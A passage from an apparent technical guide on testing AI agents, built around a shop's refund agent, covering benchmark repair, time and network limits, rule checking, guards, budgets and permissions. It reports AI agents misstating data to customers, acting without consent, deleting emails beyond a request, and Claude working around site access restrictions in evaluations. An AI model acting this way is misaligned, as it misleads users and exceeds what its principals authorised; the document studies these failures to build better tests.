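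Drift is the easiest of these to catch automatically. Buchanan and colleagues had several language models label the defects, and the cheaper ones agreed poorly about which tasks had drifted. Rerunning the reference solutions found the drift without judgement, because every case of drift broke the task's reference solution. A team can run the same check every night. A failure shows that something has changed, but someone still has to find out whether the fault is in the environment, the verifier or the reference solution.

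The usual remedy is to remove each dependency or pin it to an exact version. Pinning can't fully control a model that runs on another company's servers. *DreamBench-SWE* warns that the model behind the name "gpt-5.5" may change, so its researchers may be unable to reproduce a run even if everything else stays the same.

For tasks with too few resources, Buchanan and colleagues raised the limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and verifier needed. This gives the agent enough resources to complete the task, while Anthropic's 3x limit allows short peaks above the amount a task specifies. A task could use both rules. If its reference solution needs 2 GB, it could guarantee 3 GB and kill the container at 9 GB, provided that trials at the two levels give similar scores.

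Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and harness on the test versions from before and after the repairs. Some scores rose by as much as 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order, and no combination moved more than three places. The gains came mostly from a few tasks. Pass rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to over 50%, mainly because the old verifiers had rejected valid solutions.

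Some repairs lowered scores. One task's verifier had no correct answer to compare against because the environment was broken, so it accepted wrong answers. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53% to 37%. The two weakest combinations also scored slightly lower overall on the new version because they rarely solved the hard tasks that the repairs had made possible.

A stable ranking helps someone choosing between models, but it is less useful to a shop that wants to know whether its agent completes 85% or 95% of refunds, because errors in the tasks can easily hide a difference of that size. Defects also waste money. In an earlier summary of the work, Buchanan and colleagues calculated that 28.8% of the tokens used in failed trials of the changed tasks went to work that was shown to be solvable in the repaired version.

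### How much time is enough?

Time limits had an even larger effect on some comparisons. More than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the Codex harness scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, a simpler harness made for Terminal-Bench. The gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times the normal time. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the extra time shrank the gap from 30 points to 5.

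Terminus-2 was therefore mostly slower rather than less able to solve the tasks. Several small open models also solved more tasks as their time limits rose, but they stopped improving well short of the full set, so the time limits did not cause their remaining failures.

An agent that runs out of time may still have finished the task. Of the timed-out trials that Buchanan and colleagues graded, 11.8% passed, because the agent had already left the environment in the right state. A refund agent, for example, might issue the refund, send the email and then run out of time while writing its closing message. The harness should record the timeout and still run the verifier.

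The right time limit depends on what the test is for. A researcher who wants to know what a model can do should give it plenty of time. A shop should use the limit its customers will experience, because an agent that takes eight hours to issue a refund is no use in a live chat. The shop can also run some trials with a much longer limit to learn whether the agent's failures come from slowness or from wrong decisions.

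### When old results are still usable

Repairing a test raises the question of what to do with results from the earlier version. Terminal-Bench settled this in version 4.0 with a numbering rule. Each release has three numbers, and the one that goes up tells users what they need to do:

| Number that goes up | What changed | Old results | Example from the refund task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Tasks, instructions, tools, data or the agent's resources | Rerun the trials | The shop changes the refund tool's description |
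| Second | The verifier | Grade the old trials again | The verifier no longer rejects a second lookup |
| Third | Documentation, an unreliable reference solution, or a newly pinned dependency | Reuse them | A developer corrects a typing error in the test's notes |

Version 4.0 required a rerun. The maintainers gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach, and adjusted memory and processing power using Anthropic's method. They fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Of the eight removed, two were too easy to distinguish between models, two led models to refuse, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved faults or compatibility problems.

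Regrading is much cheaper than rerunning because it needs no calls to the model under test, but it is possible only if the team has kept the evidence. For the refund task, the evidence is the final database and transcript of every trial, as well as the score.

If a package has already changed and you pin the new version, older trials will have run in a different environment from later ones. Their results remain comparable only if the pinned version behaves like the one they used. Rerunning a few of the older trials is a simple way to check.

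### Limiting the network

A test with open internet access can affect people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things on real websites that its developers had not intended, such as submitting a sensitive form and working around data access restrictions. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

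The suspension lasts until Anthropic has verified its security and monitoring, according to a summary of the report on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). Anthropic also thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network.

Clear instructions help, but they don't block a network connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers earlier tests in which Claude was told that it had no internet access, although a configuration error had left the environment connected. The tester has to check for a connection directly by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment, using the agent's network settings. If the request succeeds, the batch should not start.

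The refund task needs only the order database, the approval tool, a fake payment service and a fake mail server that stores messages without delivering them. The harness can block everything else. It can also call the model from outside the agent's container, so that the container needs no internet connection. *DreamBench-SWE* runs its agent program inside the container, so the container must be able to reach the model provider. The benchmark leaves the network open and relies on instructions to the agent not to use it. Allowing connections only to the model provider's addresses would be safer.

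Agents that do research on the web are harder to isolate because they need pages to read. Saved copies of websites let them search and follow links without accessing the live sites. Like recorded tool sessions, the copies don't change, but they eventually go out of date.

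## How do you state rules that every run must obey?

Once the environment works, a tester can give the agent hundreds of different refund requests. Writing down the right outcome for each would take a long time, but some requirements apply to all of them. For example, the agent should never refund more than the customer paid. Programmers have tested ordinary software against general rules like this for more than twenty years, and much of their method carries over to agents.

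### Property-based testing

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a tool for testing Haskell programs. The programmer writes a property as a function, and the tool evaluates it on random inputs. The programmer can also write a custom generator, the code that produces the inputs.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give a more formal definition. For a program *f* and a property *P*, the test samples inputs to check the claim that

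*P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is true for every valid input *x*.

A sample can't prove this claim, but one input that makes *P* false disproves it. Such an input is a counterexample.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a faulty sorting function. The function picks one number from a list, puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, and drops any duplicates of it. The property is that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, including repeats. Checking only the order would miss the bug, because a list with missing numbers can still be in order.

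Random testing soon generates a list with a duplicate, such as [8, 3, 5, 3, −2], and the test fails. The testing library then shrinks the counterexample by trying simpler lists and keeping any that still fail. Here it would end at [0, 0], which makes the cause much easier to see.

For software that stores data, the input can be a sequence of actions. *Stateful testing*, from the documentation of the Python testing library Hypothesis, describes how the library combines actions into whole tests and searches for sequences that fail. Hypothesis can also check a rule after every step. A developer could give it four actions for the refund system: look up an order, refund an amount, request approval, and lose the payment service's next reply. Hypothesis might shrink a failing sequence of thirty actions to two, a lost reply followed by a refund. This testing needs no model, and it tries combinations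 that a developer writing tests by hand might miss.

### What changes when the program is an agent

The generator has to produce a whole situation for the agent, not just a list of numbers. For the refund task, it can vary the starting data (prices, the number of orders, earlier partial refunds), the wording of the request, and the faults in the tools. The test then checks the property against the transcript and the environment state.

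The generator must also produce cases where each rule applies. Order 1042 cost $60, so a correct run never needs approval. If all the generated orders are this cheap, an agent that ignores the approval rule could pass every trial. QuickCheck lets programmers observe the distribution of their test data, and an agent's testers should likewise count the trials in which each rule applied.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026) encountered this problem in *AgentLTL* with a rule that every file path, name or number in an answer must appear in some tool result. A refusal contains none of these, so it passes. When they told models to answer only from retrieved evidence, more answers passed, but for the larger models most of the improvement came from refusals.

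A bigger change is that an agent's failure may not recur. *Notes on the implementation of Hypothesis stateful testing* (2015) mentions that Hypothesis reports a test as flaky if the same sequence doesn't fail twice. Jing and colleagues accept only bugs that a suitable input triggers every time. Agent failures are often intermittent but still count, so a refund issued without approval breaks the rule even if the next ten trials obey it.

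This means shrinking can take many trials. Suppose an agent skips the lookup in 20% of trials on a long request that includes a complaint about the delivery, and the tester removes the complaint and tries again. One violation would show that the shorter request still causes the problem, but one clean trial is weak evidence that it doesn't, because the original request also gave clean trials 80% of the time. If the shorter request still failed at the 20% rate, it would take 14 trials for the chance of seeing no violations to fall below 5% (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). For a failure that occurs in 2% of trials, it would take 149. Testers should therefore remove large parts of the request first and reserve shrinking for serious failures.

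Some properties compare two runs, and testing them is called metamorphic testing. If a customer rewords the request, or the price of order 1043 goes up, the agent should still refund $60 for order 1042 and nothing else. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the approach for agents, among other systems, because many of their tasks have no single correct answer.

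*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) collected 191 such relations from research on language processing, implemented 36, and ran about 560,000 tests on three older models. It warns that a violation doesn't point to its cause the way a failed software test often does. With an agent, the wording may not be the cause, since two runs of the same request can also differ. The tester should run each version several times and compare the failure rates.

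### Three rules for the refund agent

In plain logic, three rules for the refund task are:

- Refund cap: for every order, at every moment, the total refunded is no more than the amount paid.
- Lookup rule: for every refund, there is an earlier successful lookup of the same order.
- Approval rule: for every refund that brings the total for the customer's request above $100, there is an earlier approval for at least that total.

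Small differences in wording change which refunds a rule allows. "No refund above $100 without approval" is shorter, but it would let an agent refund $60 and then $85 without approval. The earlier property, "no order receives more than one refund", would reject a shop's legitimate partial refunds of $20 and $40 on a $60 order. The refund cap allows them, but it also allows an accidental second refund of $20, so you still need the state check.

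A rule that requires an earlier lookup must also require that the lookup succeeded. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for a shop whose agent must identify customers before opening their orders. The rule requires that an earlier identity check succeeded, that the order exists and that it belongs to this customer. If the rule required only that the check had been run, the agent could open anyone's order after a failed check.

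A short program can check all three refund rules:

```python
from collections import Counter

def broken_rules(events, paid):
    looked_up, refunded, approved = set(), Counter(), 0
    broken = []
    for e in events:
        if e.type == "lookup" and e.ok:
            looked_up.add(e.order)
        elif e.type == "approval" and e.ok:
            approved = max(approved, e.amount)
        elif e.type == "refund" and e.ok:
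            refunded[e.order] += e.amount
            total = sum(refunded.values())
            if refunded[e.order] > paid[e.order]:
                broken.append(("refund cap", e))
            if e.order not in looked_up:
                broken.append(("lookup rule", e))
            if total > 100 and approved < total:
                broken.append(("approval rule", e))
    return broken
```

The list of events should come from the services' own logs, because a transcript doesn't show a refund whose reply was lost. This version assumes one customer request and no refunds before the trial. If an agent looks up both orders and refunds them without approval, the program returns one violation, at the refund that takes the total to $145. If the agent refunds order 1042 twice and reverses one payment, the program still finds the violation, because it checks the total after each refund.

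*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes similar automatic checks at BMW and Amazon Web Services. The tests record an agent's run in OpenTelemetry, a common format for software logs, and apply assertions to the record.

The three rules don't catch every error. For example, an agent could obey all three by looking up order 1043 first, then refund $85 that nobody asked for. That error is a matter of permissions.

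### States, order and completion

A program can check the refund cap at any moment from the records alone, because the cap is about a single state. The lookup and approval rules are about the order of events, so the program needs the history too. A third kind of rule requires something to happen eventually, such as a confirmation email after a refund.

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for all three, with operators for "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) uses it to check agents' runs. The email rule becomes "always, if there is a refund, then eventually there is an email". Elkoussy and Perez add "for every", so that one rule can cover all the files or order numbers in a run.

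Beginners can easily make mistakes in this logic. In its standard form, "no refund until a lookup" also requires a lookup to happen at some point, so a run in which the agent rightly does nothing would fail. To allow that run, the rule must also say "or there is never a refund". For a policy as short as the shop's, ordinary code is easier to write and review.

The kind of rule determines when a program can detect a violation:

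| Rule | What it concerns | Can an unfinished run break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds never exceed the amount paid | Every state | Yes, at the refund that goes over |
| A lookup precedes every refund | Order of events | Yes, at the refund without a lookup |
| Approval precedes any refund that takes the total above $100 | Order of events | Yes, at the refund without approval |
| A confirmation email follows every refund | Eventual completion | No, the agent could still send it |

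A program can't confirm that the agent has obeyed the first three rules until the run ends, because the agent's next call might break them. The shop's rule about sending exactly one email combines two kinds of rule. A program can detect a second email immediately, but it has to wait until the run ends to establish that the agent sent none. Adding a deadline, such as "within three tool calls of the refund", lets the program detect a missing email earlier.

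Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, check every prefix of a run, meaning the steps from the start up to a given point. They count a tool call as valid if the tool exists, the arguments fit, and the current state allows the action. They also record the position of the first invalid call. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 followed an unchecked plan and completed 94% of the tasks, but only 47% of its runs had no invalid calls.

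The position of the first error helps a developer find where a run went wrong, but failing every run that contains an invalid call would be too strict. If the model requests a refund of "sixty" dollars, gets an error and corrects the amount, the customer loses nothing.

Rules about order can also be too strict. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on tasks with simple arithmetic tools, and all seven scored lowest on the overall order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. The researchers derived those checks from one reference run per task, so some of the failures may be harmless changes of order.

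They combine the results into a weighted score, which is useful for training because it rewards partial progress. An agent that obeys nine equally weighted rules and breaks the tenth would score 0.9. For a rule that every run must obey, a single violation should fail the run.

### Passing runs that broke the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often a run passes its test despite such violations, an outcome they call "corrupt success". They ran three models, all since superseded, four times on each airline and retail task in *τ-bench*. GPT-5 then judged each run from the transcript, the policy and the expected result.

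The judge checked whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether it described the policy and the data correctly, and whether it had done what it claimed. It also checked whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. A pass with even one violation counted as corrupt.

| Model | Tasks | Passed the benchmark | Passed with no violation | Share of passes that were corrupt |
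|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In one GPT-5 run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but transferred her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. The run passed because the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. In another case, Kimi changed a booking correctly but told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. When the customer's chosen payment method failed, Kimi switched to a gift card without asking.

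The judge's false alarms make little difference to these results. The researchers read all 131 airline runs it flagged and confirmed 124. Removing the other seven would lower the corrupt share from 27% to about 25% for GPT-5 and from 78% to about 75% for Mistral. The retail results had less human checking. Across both domains, the researchers confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen findings, and an automatic comparison with the expected actions supported 215 of another 238.

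Missed violations are a more serious problem. These checks started from violations the judge had reported, so they can't show how many it overlooked. GPT-5 also judged its own runs. If it was more lenient with them, its lead over the other models is partly measurement error. The finding that about a quarter or more of each model's airline passes were corrupt is therefore more reliable than the comparison between models.

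The figures also don't predict how many runs would break rules like the three for refunds. Actions against the policy made up only 24% to 35% of the violations in the airline runs, depending on the model. False statements about the policy or the data made up 35% for GPT-5, 55% for Mistral and 65% for Kimi. A program can compare a stated departure time with the tool's result, but a person or a model usually has to judge whether an account of the cancellation rules is misleading.

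### Testing a rule and enforcing it

A program can test whether a trial obeyed a rule after it ends, or act as a guard that checks each tool call before it runs. Kamath and colleagues built a guard called Agent-C, which rejects any call that would break a rule and makes the model produce another. On *τ-bench*, this raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks.

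The 100% follows from the design, since a call that breaks a written rule never reaches the tool. It doesn't cover requirements that nobody wrote down. A guard also can't make a model carry out a required call, such as sending an email. If that call is still missing when the model tries to finish, Agent-C can only end the run with an error.

Blocking can also do harm. In one setting, Elkoussy and Perez blocked each forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the model repeated it, which raised compliance for five of seven models. A stricter setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and three of the models complied less than they had without any guard. In the refund task, ending the run after the payment would leave the customer without a confirmation.

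Guards can fail when several actions happen at once. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000, where one spends $45,000 while the other spends $60,000. Each stays within the budget by its own count, but together they exceed it. The same could happen if a model requests refunds of $60 and $85 in one step and the harness checks both before carrying out either. The guard has to check and record each request before it checks the next, and you can test this with a scripted model.

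The agent should be tested without the guard, in an isolated environment, to measure how often the model tries to break the rules, and with the guard to see what customers would experience. If the harness doesn't log blocked calls, an agent that attempts a forbidden refund every day will look as reliable as one that never does.

### Who writes the rules?

The shop's policy is in English, so someone has to turn it into rules that a program can check. Elkoussy and Perez expect subject experts to do this, which adds to the cost. Kamath and colleagues found that leading models can translate policies into Agent-C's rule language.

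Translating a policy into a rule can lose a condition. The policy in *τ-bench* allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues' version accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, so it doesn't check that the card exists. Sterling points out that a system will enforce a badly written rule as strictly as a good one.

Most of the evidence on model-written properties comes from ordinary software. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent read 100 Python packages, write property tests and report apparent bugs. It produced 984 reports, and the researchers judged 28 of a sample of 50 to be valid. The agent sometimes mistook a deliberate choice for a bug. For example, it reported that a date library sometimes placed Easter on a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers replied that this was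 intended and due to a difference between calendars.

In October 2026, Naziri and colleagues tested the same approach on ten larger programs, including databases, compilers and software that runs language models. The agent, now using Claude Opus 5, took about 78% of its properties from documentation. For example, according to the manual for the ArangoDB database, one function replaces every occurrence of a piece of text. The agent compared this function with Python's version and found that ArangoDB's returned the wrong result for an empty text.

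The researchers filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of these bugs. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3, and 68 were still waiting for a decision. Only 24 of the 180 bugs made a program crash, raise an error or stop responding. The rest produced wrong results, which a test can find only if it has a rule to check them against.

Model-written tests can raise many false alarms, despite the low number of rejections. In a separate sample of 30 failures from the agent's tests, only 9 were real bugs. For the 180 reports, a model first discarded false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced each bug they filed.

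Counting confirmed bugs also doesn't show how many a model misses. Jing and colleagues measured this by planting 365 bugs in Python libraries. Models told to write property tests found 42% to 83% of them. Given a more open request, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped after exposing one bug. A shop that asks a model to draft its rules should therefore tell it to cover the whole policy.

None of these studies tested rules for agents. A compiler usually fails again on the same input, its manual describes what it should do, and its maintainers can settle disputes. The refund agent fails intermittently, and its policy is only four lines long. If a customer asks for one refund in the morning and another in the afternoon, it's unclear from the policy whether the $100 limit applies to each refund or to their total. A model can write a rule for either reading, but the shop has to decide which reading is correct.

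Naziri and colleagues also found that a rule is hard to test if the program doesn't show the relevant behaviour. The rule that an agent must "consider store credit before refunding" has this problem, since the agent may do so without leaving any record. The shop could instead require the agent to call a tool that returns the store-credit offer, and then check that the call came before the refund.

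## How do you test limits on time, memory, money and tool calls?

The refund policy's limit of 12 tool calls is a property like the shop's other rules. Resource limits raise two further problems. The tester must measure usage reliably, and a run can exceed a limit even while the harness is checking it.

The losses can be large. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of overspending from public agent software projects, including one from a user who lost about $2,150. Khan searched for such reports, so the number doesn't show how common overspending is.

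### Totals, peaks and rates

| Kind of limit | Examples | A run breaks it if | Where to get the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | Tool calls, tokens, money, elapsed time | The sum goes over the limit | The harness's counter, the provider's usage records and bill, a clock outside the agent's environment |
| Peak | Memory, open processes | The highest value at any moment goes over | The operating system |
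| Rate | Calls per minute | Any one-minute period contains too many | The harness's log of call times, the provider's own count |

The harness runs every tool call, so it can count them exactly, but the tester has to decide which calls count towards the limit. If the model requests one refund and the harness sends it three times because of timeouts, the model has made one call and the payment service has received three. Calls by subagents should count towards the main agent's total, or the agent could avoid the limit by delegating.

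The tests should include a run that uses exactly its limit. In Ye and Tan's definitions, a run obeys its budget if it uses no more than the limit, but it ends as a violation once its use equals the limit. With a limit of 12 calls, a refund run that makes exactly 12 would be both allowed and in violation. The shop's policy is "at most 12", so the harness should allow the twelfth call and refuse the thirteenth.

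The harness calculates the cost of each call by multiplying the tokens the provider reports by their price. This figure is wrong if the price has changed or the provider leaves out some usage, which Khan notes can happen when a reply is cancelled partway through. A team should therefore compare its totals with the bill.

Limiting steps doesn't reliably limit spending. Khan ran a retry loop with a $0.02 budget under five existing controls, and all five overspent in all 30 runs. Three counted steps or turns, and the other two tracked dollars but checked only after each call. In a related test, spending under a step limit reached about 14 times the budget.

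Memory peaks can be too short for ordinary monitoring to catch. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured coding agents on 144 tasks. In the most extreme case, memory averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB. Such bursts lasted one or two seconds, so a program that sampled memory every ten seconds would usually miss them. *Control Group v2*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a counter that records the highest memory use of a group of processes, which the tester can read once at the end. Memory use can briefly exceed a hard limit, so a peak slightly above the limit doesn't prove that enforcement was switched off.

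A test of a per-minute rate limit should count the calls in the 60 seconds starting at each call, because counting by clock minute can miss a burst. If an agent makes 60 calls in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next, each clock minute contains only 60 calls, but the service has received 120 in two seconds.

Short bursts of requests can also fail, because Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, according to its *Rate limits*. The limits apply to a whole organisation, so other agents use up the same allowance. For Claude models, AWS's *rate limits* lists response headers that report how many requests remain.

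### Why the agent's own count is not enough

An agent sees only its conversation, which may leave out the harness's retries, the memory its tools use and the traffic from other agents. It can also misjudge its own work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on tasks for a set time and timed them from outside the container. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. In one run, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds and answered after 15 minutes.

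The researchers also asked agents how long their finished runs had taken. The answers were close when the agents could see timestamps. Without timestamps, Fable and Astra were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 5.4.

Agents also struggle to predict their token use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues asked eight models, which are now old, to estimate their token use on programming tasks before starting. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, where 1 is perfect, and every model tended to underestimate. Telling an agent to spend no more than $2.00 may influence it, but only the harness can enforce the limit.

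### How spending passes a limit that the harness checks

Suppose the shop gives an agent a queue of refund requests and $2.00 for model calls. The agent divides the queue among four subagents that work in parallel, and each call costs up to $0.30. After each call, the harness adds the cost to a shared total and starts no more calls once the total reaches $2.00.

When the total stands at $1.99, all four subagents can still have a call in progress. If each call costs $0.30, the total rises to $3.19. With a budget *B*, *n* parallel calls and a maximum cost *c* per call, spending can approach

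*B* + *n* × *c* = $2.00 + 4 × $0.30 = $3.20.

A single agent can exceed its budget by almost a full call's usage, because the provider reports total usage only when the call ends. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the harness stopped it. Test reports should therefore give actual usage as well as the configured limit. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) includes any such excess in its usage totals.

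Checking before each call doesn't solve the problem if the check leaves the total unchanged. As with the two agents in Sterling's example of a shared budget, all four subagents could pass it at once. *Agent libOS* (2026) separates this kind of check from a reservation, which sets the money aside:

1. Before a call, the harness checks that at least $0.30 is available and deducts it. A lock makes this a single step, so two subagents can't claim the same money.
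2. If less than $0.30 is available, the harness refuses the call.
3. When the call ends, the harness returns whatever the call didn't use. A call that cost $0.05 gives back $0.25.

Spending plus reservations can then never exceed $2.00. If a call ends without a clear result, the provider's charge may be unknown to the harness. Agent libOS counts the full reservation as spent unless it has a better measurement or confirmation that the call never started.

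Reservations can block calls that the budget could pay for. Three calls in progress reserve $0.90, so the harness will refuse a fourth once actual spending passes $0.80. The refused subagent should wait for the other calls to finish and retry before giving up. Khan's default method reserved about six times the actual cost on average. Exact token counts brought reservations close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds per call.

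The guarantee also depends on $0.30 being a true maximum. A harness can measure the input and cap the length of the output, but Khan warns that some providers also charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the cap doesn't cover. For those models, the harness has to apply the provider's own limits on reasoning first.

Another approach is to give each subagent its own allowance and deduct it from the main agent's budget. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, does this. An early version had two bugs that a short test could catch. It accepted negative allowances, so giving a subagent −$1.00 would have raised the main agent's budget by $1.00. It also let runs continue after they had used up their dollar budget.

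### A test that tells the designs apart

The overspending depends on timing, so an ordinary trial may not reveal it. A mock model can force the worst case by holding back its replies. In this test, $1.40 of the $2.00 is already spent, and each of four subagents tries to make one call that costs exactly $0.30.

```python
def test_parallel_calls_stay_within_budget():
    budget = Budget(limit=200, spent=140, max_call=30)   # cents
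    model = MockModel(cost=30, hold_replies=True)
    subagents = start_subagents(4, model, budget)
    wait_until(lambda: model.calls + budget.refusals == 4)
    model.release_replies()
    subagents.finish()
    assert model.calls == 2
    assert budget.spent == 200
```

A harness that checks only after each call never refuses anyone here, so all four calls start:

| Design | Calls started | Final spending |
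|---|---|---|
| Check after each call | 4 | $2.60 |
| Check before each call, without reserving | 4 | $2.60 |
| Reserve $0.30 before each call | 2 | $2.00 |
| Divide the remaining $0.60 equally | 0 | $1.40 |

The mock has to hold its replies because the calls might otherwise run one after another. The first would then bring the total to $1.70 and the second to $2.00, at which point the faulty harness would stop and pass the test. The test also has to count the calls, because a harness that refused every call would stay within the budget.

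Khan ran a similar experiment with a live model. Three subagents shared a budget of $0.0006, and each call cost $0.00023. Without a lock, all three passed the budget check and together overspent in all 30 trials. With a lock and reservations, they did not overspend in any of 30 trials. The trials were nearly identical, so they confirm how the fault works but not how often it would occur in practice. Khan also wrote a budget library in Rust that makes this mistake a compile error.

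### An experiment with memory limits

Memory limits matter most for agents that write and run their own programs. A program can load a whole file into memory or read only the parts it needs, a piece at a time. *SkillEffect* (Wang and Shi, 2026) compared the two approaches on 24 tasks with six kinds of data, including spreadsheets and DNA sequences. On the largest files, both gave the same answers, but loading everything took roughly 4 to 24 times as much memory.

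The researchers chose six memory caps before seeing any results and had the operating system enforce them. They ran each program three times under each cap. A run passed only if the program exited normally with a correct answer, the memory measurement was valid, the system used no disk space as extra memory, and no out-of-memory event occurred. A task counted as completed only if all three runs passed.

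| Memory cap | Tasks completed by loading the whole file | Tasks completed by reading only what was needed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 MiB | 0 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| 128 MiB | 0 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| 256 MiB | 4 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| 512 MiB | 20 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| 1,024 MiB | 20 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| 2,048 MiB | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

In 195 of the 750 successful runs, the program reached its memory limit, but the system freed enough memory for it to continue.

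Wang and Shi also separated memory failures from wrong answers. The economical programs failed 12 tasks at 64 MiB, and the system killed all 36 runs of those tasks for lack of memory. A third set of programs, which a small language model wrote with instructions to save memory, gave correct answers on only 9 of the 24 tasks even at the highest cap. On those nine tasks, they did as well as the economical programs at every cap.

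SkillEffect detects certain programs that use a lot of memory and runs a checked version that uses less. In a separate test on 16 tasks, an agent given no information about memory chose to load the whole file every time, and SkillEffect replaced all 16 programs. It also reserves memory much as a harness can reserve money. When up to 16 processes competed for four places, exactly four got one in each of nine runs.

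Wang and Shi picked tasks in which it matters how a program reads a file, so the results can't show how often agents' programs would run out of memory on other tasks. SkillEffect also covers only six kinds of computation, all local and read-only, so it could not protect a refund.

### When a tight limit stops good work

With a 256 MiB memory limit, 20 of the 24 programs that loaded the whole file failed, although all of them could compute the right answer. If a tester records only "fail", a developer may look for a logic error. Time limits cause the same confusion. Ye and Tan gave a model without extended reasoning 30 seconds for each of 50 logic puzzles. It solved 70% and timed out on 26%, so most of the failures were probably timeouts.

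Each trial should therefore record both whether the outcome was correct and whether the run stayed within its limits. Out of 100 refund trials, 90 might be correct and within the limits, 6 correct but over a limit, and 4 wrong. The shop can learn about the six only by running trials with a loose limit or none.

Correct runs from those trials are also the best basis for setting a limit, but one run per task is too few. When Bai and colleagues ran the same model on the same problem four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average. In extreme cases, runs of the same task differed 30-fold.

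Limits need to be based on separate measurements for each model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion on the same set of tasks. A token limit based on Opus 5's runs could stop Sonnet 5 before it finishes tasks it can solve. The totals don't show which model costs more, because prices per token differ.

Setting the limit above the usual range of correct runs may sacrifice little accuracy. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest of the four runs to the next, then levelled off. Agents reopened and re-edited the same files more often in the expensive runs.

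Ye and Tan told a pair of agents about a budget of 50,000 tokens and allowed them three rounds of revision instead of six on 70 programming problems. The agents used 90% fewer tokens and solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% without the budget. The drop in problems solved could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

The meaning of a violation depends on where the limit came from. The limit of 12 tool calls is part of the shop's policy, so a run with 13 calls fails even if the refund is correct. If a tester set a token limit based on past runs, a run that exceeds it but issues the correct refund is a reason to read the transcript and perhaps raise the limit.

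## How do you test that an agent stayed within its permissions?

An agent can stay within its resource limits, obey all three refund rules and still refund order 1043 without being asked to. To catch this, a tester has to distinguish what the agent's credentials allow from what the user's request authorizes.

Credentials, such as logins and access keys, determine what the agent's tools can do. The shop's refund tool has to work for any order, so the payment service will accept a refund of order 1043 as well as order 1042, but this customer's request authorizes only the refund of order 1042 and the accompanying email.

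Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for files in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. Being able to delete the files in a workspace does not give an agent permission to delete them. In their opening example, a user asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete, and it deletes a few. They were only promotions, so she loses nothing important, but she had asked for a list.

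### Requests the tools should refuse

A developer can test credentials without a model by sending requests to the tools under the agent's login. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several places to limit an agent, including the tools it can see, the arguments it can pass, the data it gets back and the powers of its subagents. Each of these gives the refund suite a pair of requests:

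| Limit on | Should fail | Should succeed |
|---|---|---|
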